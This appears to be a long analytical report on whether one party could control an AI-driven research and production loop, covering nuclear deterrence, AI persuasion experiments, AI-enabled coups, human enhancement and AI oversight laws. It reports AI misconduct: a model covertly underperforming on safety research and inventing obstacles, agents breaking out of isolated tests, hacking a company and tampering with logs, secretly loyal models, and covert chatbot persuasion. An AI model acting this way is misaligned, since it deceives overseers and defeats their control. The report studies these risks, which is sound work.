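There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten submarines survives, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. In reality the chances would probably not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection might reveal every submarine, or a good countermeasure might hide them all.

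Submarines are hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater and the oceans are huge and noisy. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. It could also search satellite images for the truck-mounted launchers that Russia and China move between hiding places. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a "transparent ocean" and exposed launchers could give one state a "strategic monopoly". *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) had already argued that sensors and data analysis were making such forces vulnerable.

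The hiding side has cheap countermeasures. It can play submarine recordings underwater, build dummy launchers, hang netting over roads and drive the real launchers faster. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, point out that none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even help the hider more than the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

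The Cold War offers a partial precedent. For a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed all the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons at once.

Missile defence is difficult mainly because attacking is cheaper than defending. Winter-Levy says the United States has been considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could reverse this cost advantage. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always defeat the defence by building more missiles. But if AI cuts the price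 of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, it makes sense for the defender to build more interceptors.

That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and the rival could still add decoys. Even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

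The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects some savings there, because a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. A party that controlled the whole loop might save much more, since its robots would also do the manufacturing. But a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a rival could use other means of delivery, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is already developing.

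Attacks on nuclear command systems may be the most plausible use of AI, since AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software. But governments protect these networks heavily and build in a lot of redundancy. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if a nuclear attack seems to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would therefore probably only delay retaliation, and the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons.

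This route is most likely to fail at the decision to attack. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network or rehearse the destruction of every submarine, so it has to estimate its chance of success from a model. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon adds that better AI cannot remove every source of uncertainty. For example, if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, nobody can predict the choice. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* argues that a large lead might make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk.

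These arguments are weaker if the leader's technology improves very fast. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could change their conclusion, because their case relies on a long exchange of moves and countermoves. A country can put up netting in weeks but needs years to build more submarines. Pimpale points out that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than tens of millions. That would remove one reason leaders have had for restraint.

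A rival that saw its deterrent weakening might act before losing it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have often started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that a government would risk nuclear war over data centres that looked harmless, but think it might if the other side's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a threatened country might let more officers order a launch, or automate its retaliation. Either step would make the country harder to disarm and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

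Nuclear deterrence leaves much of the world exposed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they can credibly threaten to use them only over something vital. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with far better AI could win wars of this kind without attacking its nuclear rivals. If the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world, but it could still defend its own territory. The winner would have enormous power but not a decisive strategic advantage.

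### How far persuasion could go

A party that could persuade people would have less need to fight them, and AI systems can now persuade people better than very skilled humans can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the policy by text with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

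A conversation with a debater moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.6 points more than the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. Among those who had opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

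Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the gap vanished. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from supplying more information, with no sign of an irresistible insight into people. AI also influenced what people did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

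Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The study recruited 3,160 people who had used a general-purpose assistant, built for the study, for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants argued covertly against the users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

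The covert version reached few people. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people never met the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But low reach explains only part of the result. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a measure that compares the change with how widely people's answers vary. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on those it reached was therefore about

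0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument.

People in the covert group were also more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that secretly pushed its views would therefore have to choose between a small effect and a greater risk of discovery, particularly if outsiders regularly tested its chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, so a company that trained a model to push its views might have a larger effect. Even a 1-point change could decide a close election but would not make a population obedient.

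The main obstacle to mass persuasion is getting people to listen. A party that wanted power might be able to avoid this obstacle by concentrating on a few hundred generals, ministers and engineers, many of whom may already ask AI systems for advice. They would start the conversations themselves and expect long answers. Neither experiment tested this kind of persuasion, and I think it is a more serious danger than covert persuasion of the public. However, these people have colleagues who can argue back, and they can consult AI systems from other companies, unless one company supplies them all.

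### When rulers stop needing people

Rulers who cannot persuade people have usually had to rely on force, and they have needed other people to use it. In August 1991 a group that included the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take power in Moscow. Officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Workers can also strike, taxpayers can withhold money, and officials can leak or delay plans. An automated loop could remove all these checks.

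*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, such as a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside an AI company could instead train its models to be secretly loyal to one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to models they helped to build. If the armed forces later bought robots and drones that ran on these models, that person would control the machines. Leaders of an AI project could also keep its best systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military networks.

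In his chapter, Fearon makes an argument about advanced AI in general that also applies here. A brilliant weapon design is useless until people have built the factories and made thousands of small decisions about how to produce and use the weapon, and those people want different things. Before robots could replace an army, people would have to pay for, build and test them. Legislators and rival officers could demand to know whose orders the robots would follow.

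One answer is that a coup needs only part of an army. Small forces have often seized capitals while other units stood aside, so a few thousand robots might be enough. Fearon's argument would also weaken as AI systems took over more of those thousands of decisions. Such a coup is therefore most likely to fail early, while human engineers and soldiers can still inspect the machines and refuse to deploy them.

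*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the same leverage without any coup. In its view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would be much weaker if the government were funded by taxes on AI companies.

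AI systems could come to run the whole loop even if nobody wanted that or set out to control it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for more of it. Investments or government payments might keep people comfortable for a long time while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. Eventually people might have to compete with AI systems for land and energy, and be unable to afford either.

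*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating work does not by itself mean losing power permanently. People may still have the legal right to decide, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but have great political influence in most democracies because they vote and own property.

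Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in states that still need their children as workers and soldiers. No state has yet stopped needing its people's labour, so we have not seen what happens to voters when one does. Governments that rely on oil revenue are the closest comparison, and few of them are democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change.

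The least certain part of the theory is that the loss would be permanent. People would have to keep giving up influence for years while they still had the votes to stop. They might do so if every country feared falling behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop learning skills they think AI will soon take over. This would make the change harder to reverse, much as the Polar Inuit could not go back to kayaks once nobody knew how to build them.

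### The owner or the AI system

A ruler with an army of machines would be powerful only if the machines obeyed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies whether they would as the main disagreement between two groups of experts who both expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" think whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and use it to dominate everyone else, while supporters of the "extinction doctrine" think the builders will lose control of it.

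Rendall and colleagues take the possible loss of control very seriously. Training rewards an AI system for what it does, and reveals little about why it does it. A system with aims of its own could therefore behave as its trainers wished until it was strong enough to disobey them. Whatever its aims were, more resources and less interference would probably help it achieve them. But this argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is limited. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

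Nuclear deterrence might also work differently against an AI system. Deterrence relies on threatening something the attacker values, and a system with its own aims might not value cities. It would presumably value its data centres, chip factories and power stations, which missiles could also destroy if people knew where they were.

Some evidence suggests that today's systems do not always do the work their owners want. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when the work was framed as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6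 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its automated monitors mostly missed the problem.

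Astra completed about three eighths fewer items in the safety version of the tasks, which shows that choosing a project gives people only partial control over it. The result is not evidence that Astra was directing OpenAI's research or trying to gain power. People had chosen the projects, and people noticed that something was wrong. But if AI systems did most of a company's research and behaved this way, its safety work would fall behind without anyone deciding that it should. The company might also abandon a good safety method after mistaking the model's poor work for a failure of the method.

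OpenAI could discover this because its researchers still worked closely with the model and knew what good work looked like. A small group that ran the whole loop with machines would be in a worse position, because replacing the soldiers, officials and researchers who might disobey it would also remove the people most likely to notice if the machines stopped obeying.

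## Could an enhanced human take the loop instead of an AI system?

An enhanced human, a person whose mental abilities have been raised by genetic, surgical or computational means, might in principle become capable enough to run the loop instead of an AI system. Parents can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but choosing the highest-ranked embryo adds only a few IQ points on average, and the child takes twenty years to grow up. Running a copy of someone's brain on a computer would change far more, but it is probably decades away.

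### Choosing the best of n embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one and read its DNA. A polygenic score then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents can ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

The possible gain is limited because siblings resemble one another. Only about half of a population's genetic variation occurs between children of the same parents. Suppose a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ across the population, where the standard deviation is 15 points. Choosing the best of n embryos then raises the child's expected IQ by

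gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here i(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates in a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among each couple's embryos, which corresponds to an R² of one half. The best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points on average. The table compares their assumption with a score that explains 14% of the variation.

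| Embryos | Gain if R² = 0.5 | Gain if R² = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 |

Adding more embryos soon stops helping much, and doubling the gain from selecting among ten would take more than 500. The pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen notes in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and that the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the polygenic scores available in 2016, Gwern calculated a theoretical gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos, but less than 1 point for real patients after these losses.

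Scores have improved since then, though experts disagree about how much. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) put the average gain at about 2.5 points. The 14% in the table comes from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which takes it from a large study of siblings and treats it as the most a score of this kind could explain. The startup Herasight estimates a gain of six points from only five embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose writer declares a conflict of interest. To produce that gain under the formula above, its score would have to explain about 24% of the variation. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. The large genetic databases rely on intelligence tests that take only a few minutes, and a noisy test makes any score look less accurate than it is.

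Advertising can make the gains sound larger. In autumn 2026 Nucleus Genomics, which charges about $6,000, announced that its newest model could find a 14-point gap between embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup*, explains that this is the gap between the best and worst embryo in a batch, and cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo at about 5 points. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not offer such tests yet.

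Even if Herasight is right, six points is a small change. The same person's score typically differs by about eight points between two tests taken a month apart. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would not start a research career until about 2050. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

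### Many generations in a dish

They thought a second technology, iterated embryo selection, could produce very large changes. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Each round might take six months or less, so ten generations of selection would fit into about five years.

If every round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115. The real total would be lower because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation it depends on. Such a number would also be hard to interpret, since an IQ score compares a person with other people and nobody has ever scored that high. But according to the reading-group summary *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

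The main obstacle, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers have done this with mice but not yet reliably with humans. About ten years ago, Gwern roughly estimated that the whole process was more than ten years away and might cost between $1 million and $100 million. If a laboratory mastered the process in 2036 and then spent five years on selection, the children would reach adulthood in about 2061.

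### Rewriting genes

Selection is limited to variants that the parents or donors already have, whereas gene editing changes the DNA itself. Older CRISPR methods cut the DNA at a chosen place and rely on the cell to repair it. Base editing, a newer technique, converts one chemical letter into another without cutting both strands and usually causes less damage. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes experiments with base editing. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the researchers edited embryos that were still single cells.

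In 2025 doctors used customised base editing to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder. That is much easier than raising intelligence, because a single faulty gene caused the disorder. Suppose that 10,000 variants with equal effects account for half of the variation in IQ, and that each one is present in half of all gene copies. One edit would then add about 0.15 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would need 100 successful edits.

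Researchers would also have to know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can work with variants that tend to be inherited alongside the ones that affect the trait, but editing those would achieve nothing. Every edit also risks changing the wrong part of the genome. Editing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait, but it would require reaching billions of neurons that have already grown and connected.

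### Wiring the brain to a computer

A brain–computer interface could help an adult straight away. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, and software translates neurons' electrical activity into cursor movements or words. By September 2025 the company Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people with severe paralysis. In 2023 a Stanford team reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

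Brain implants restore lost abilities, and Bostrom doubts that they will take people far beyond normal ones. Brain surgery is risky, and our eyes already bring in information faster than we can think about it. Each brain also stores concepts in its own way, so nobody can simply download another person's knowledge of chemistry.

An interface might still let someone direct AI systems by thought. But the AI systems would do nearly all the additional thinking, and their owner could give them the same orders with a keyboard.

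### John von Neumann and the limits of one mind

Any of these methods might one day produce a person as able as John von Neumann, a mathematician who contributed to quantum mechanics, game theory, computing and the atomic bomb. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, Vinding accepts that von Neumann was a mathematical genius of the highest rank but thinks he would have been poorly suited to taking over the world. Von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces, and reportedly wanted to do so immediately, but Truman's government rejected preventive war. Vinding suggests that anyone looking for a mind suited to gaining power should study successful politicians instead.

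Von Neumann had influence, but he could only advise presidents and generals. He led a committee that in 1954 urged the government to build long-range missiles quickly, and he joined the Atomic Energy Commission the following year. His science also relied on other people. He helped design the explosives that compressed the plutonium in the first atomic bomb, but an enormous workforce had to produce the plutonium. Engineers built his computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, largely with government money. He died of cancer in 1957, aged 53.

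Von Neumann's career is only one case, and weak evidence, especially since he never tried to seize power. An enhanced person might also be more persuasive than he was. In the conversation that Vinding was answering, one participant argued that a gifted mind can do more in a technologically advanced society because it has better tools. Vinding replied that everyone else has those tools too, and that a would-be ruler would have more technology to master.

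The number of gifted people supports Vinding. If intelligence follows a bell curve even far from the average, about one person in 30,000 is at least four standard deviations above it, or roughly 250,000 people worldwide, so one more would hardly be noticeable. Someone far above all of them would be more formidable but still limited by time. A comment under *SRG 4* argues that even a person three standard deviations above von Neumann could not become an expert in every field, because each takes years to learn and memory is limited. Genetic enhancement would also do little to make people write faster, and slow writing was a large part of why elite debaters lost to AI in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

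Another comment applies I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion to people. An ultraintelligent person could design better people, who could design still better ones. The logic is the same as for AI, but each round takes about 20 years because the new designers have to grow up. By comparison, all nine doublings in the accelerating software example (r = 1.39) take 17 months.

### Copying a person into a computer

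Whole brain emulation would remove this delay. It means scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into scanning, which records the brain's structure, and "functionalization", which works out how each part behaves.

Mapping the brain's structure is the more advanced half of brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping a brain's wiring at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects that it will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 billion, which a large government could afford.

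Mapping a human brain would take a lot of time as well as money. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. A human brain is roughly 2,700 times as large, so at the same rate it would need some 270,000 years of microscope time. The Wellcome estimate also put the cost of having people check the traced connections at $7–21 billion for the mouse alone, although better AI could reduce this greatly.

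A wiring diagram does not show how strongly neurons affect one another or how they change as the brain learns. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded an entire brain of any species at the level of single neurons, and the main shortage is experimental data rather than computing hardware or algorithms. The report describes faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, as plausible within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

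If it worked, an emulated person would have most of the advantages of an AI system:

| | Enhanced person | AI system | Emulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | About 20 years per child, who inherits genes but no knowledge | Minutes, with all its knowledge | Minutes, with all their memories |
| Speed | Set by biology | Rises with better chips and software | Rises with better chips and software |
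| Lifespan | Decades | Indefinite, with backups | Indefinite, with backups |
| Coordination | Has to persuade, pay or threaten others | Copies start with the same training | Copies start with the same memories and aims |
| Dependence | Food, staff, suppliers and allies | Chips, electricity and repairs | Chips, electricity and repairs |

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines emulations typically running about a thousand times as fast as human brains, fast enough to do twenty years of study in about a week. An emulation could make a copy of itself to do a few hours' work and then end the copy. Since employers would copy the best workers, Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. An economy built on them might double every month or so.

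Karnofsky drew similar conclusions in a 2021 series of essays. In one, he argues that a machine that instantly duplicated people would cause explosive economic growth, just as copying AI researchers would. In another, he argues that "digital people" could have the same effect, and that whoever controlled their virtual surroundings could make a society very hard to change, partly because a ruler who never aged would not have to worry about succession.

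Neither account implies that a single person would end up in charge. Hanson describes a competitive economy in which clans, his term for groups of copies, trade with one another. He thinks members of a clan would trust each other unusually well, but they might not stay united. If the original person wanted to rule the world, each copy would remember wanting that, but only one could do it. The copies would also share the original's blind spots, and their experiments would run no faster than anyone else's.

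*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different worry, that an emulated person could think very fast and alter their own mind, which would make them extremely powerful and cut them off from the rest of humanity. The essay also accepts that such a person would in a sense be an AI system with mostly human values. Those values would not protect anyone else, because every tyrant in history had a human mind.

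An emulated person could therefore plausibly control the loop if robots could also do its physical work. But emulation is unlikely to arrive before an AI system that can do the same, because AI systems already do much of the loop's thinking and nobody has yet emulated even a fly. AI might speed up emulation by interpreting the scan of a human brain, but a system that could do this quickly enough to change the forecast would probably give its owner a large lead even without the emulation.

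### An enhanced dynasty

Enhanced people might achieve more as a group than any of them could alone. Suppose a small country of 10 million people used embryo selection for every child and gained six IQ points per generation. After two and a half generations, or about 65 years, its average IQ would be 15 points higher, and the number of people with an IQ above 145 would have risen from 13,500 (0.13%) to about 230,000 (2.3%). The rest of the world would have about 11 million such people, even if no other country had used the technology.

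Iterated selection could create a much larger gap, but the group would have to keep its method secret for decades while the children grew up. Its founders also could not copy their aims into those children, who might marry outsiders, move abroad or want something else. Families outside the group could buy the same service once clinics offered it. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot afford. That could entrench inequality, but rich families competing with one another would not form a single party.

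Very capable people would be most likely to affect the outcome by building AI sooner or by making it safer. MIRI thought it unclear which effect would be larger, because people can divide the work of building powerful AI more easily than the work of making it safe.

### One person with an automated workforce

Once AI systems and robots could run every step of the loop, a person who commanded them would not need to be exceptional. The machines would supply the scientific ability, practical skills and labour. The commander would only have to choose goals and get the machines to follow orders. Whether they did would depend on things such as passwords, legal ownership, public office or loyalties trained into the models. A company founder or head of state could have all of these without an enhanced brain.

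Extra intelligence would add very little. The estimate of 20 million AI researchers in one company was based on an output of 10^13 tokens a day. A commander who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, which is roughly one 60-millionth of that output. If enhancement doubled the commander's reading speed, the share would rise to about one 30-millionth, and the commander would still rely on the machines to summarise their own work.

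Of these possibilities, this one is the most likely to let a human control the loop, because it needs no advance in biology. It could happen as soon as the machines can do the physical work and reliably obey one person. Enhancement might help the commander notice if the machines stopped obeying, but six extra IQ points would help little against systems that improve every few months. The commander could also ask other AI systems to check the first ones, but would then have to decide whether to trust those.

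## What laws, agreements and institutions could keep any one party from controlling the loop?

Clumsy robots and unwritten know-how now prevent anyone from running the whole loop, but these obstacles are accidental, and engineers are working to remove them. Deliberate checks might last longer. As of December 2026, these checks were mostly reporting duties and voluntary inspections, which can help outsiders notice an attempt to take over the loop but give them little power to stop it.

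Each check covers only some steps of the loop, and each needs somebody to enforce it.

| Check | Steps it guards | Who would enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | Question, theory and experiment inside AI companies | Regulators and auditors | They see too little, or see it too late |
| Control of chips and data centres | Instrument and manufacture | The few countries that make advanced chips | Hidden chips, or favouritism |
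| Threats of sabotage | Large AI experiments | Rival states | A misjudgement starts a war |
| Competition and wide access | Theory and design | Competition authorities and customers | Dangerous abilities reach too many people |
| Law-following AI and divided authority | Use, especially by the state | Courts, legislatures and developers | Somebody retrains the AI |
| International agreements | Whichever steps they name | The countries that sign | Nobody inspects or punishes |

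### What companies have to report

Regulators hear about problems with AI products from users, competitors and academic researchers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that regulators get no such reports about a system used only inside a company. These systems are also often less restricted than the public versions. Companies may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and let them change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

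Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report standard figures on how much of their research AI systems do, how fast their algorithms are improving, what has gone wrong and how they divide their research spending. The spending figures would help economists estimate r.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics and suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would hide the most important fact, whether one company is getting far ahead of the others.

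Two American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report some information about their internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades their oversight. Developers must also send regulators a confidential summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter. They have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

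Kwon and Casper find several gaps in both laws. Each requires a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Regulators receive summaries instead of test data and have no independent way to check them. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. After passing a review, a model could become far more capable through a month of daily training and new tools, even if no single change was large enough to disclose. New York will register developers but not their internal systems.

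Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, deals with part of the checking problem. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That start may be late, since Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. In the accelerating software example (r = 1.39), annual auditors might visit only once while the software became 512 times as good.

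European and federal rules have similar gaps. The European Union's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for purely internal systems, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on unapproved deployment would not apply to a model that never left its developer.

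None of these laws limits how much research a company may automate, so a company could report everything the laws require and still take over one step of the loop after another.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Inspectors who work inside a company can see much more than a regulator who reads summaries, and they can see it earlier. This matters because some of the worst failures happen long before a model is released. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe one at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could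 not have caught this.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had let in six evaluators from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that their access is comparable to an employee's and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

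Outside reviews have already given the public better information than companies provide on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its best model could not easily replace junior researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. METR later examined the company's July models with much better access. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

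Anthropic can still redact what METR publishes, and said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR may disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so Anthropic cannot remove evidence secretly. But the details that would help rivals catch up are often the ones outsiders need to judge how far ahead Anthropic is.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors.

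Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce has only six weeks to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish anything about the internal-only models, which are the most likely to be doing OpenAI's research, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

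Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. The scheme is still an improvement on the contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which outside testers needed the company's written approval to publish anything.

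None of these inspectors can order a company to stop. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large American banks, but bank examiners represent a government that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and a company close to controlling the loop would have the most reason to withdraw such an invitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such schemes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

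### Chips and data centres

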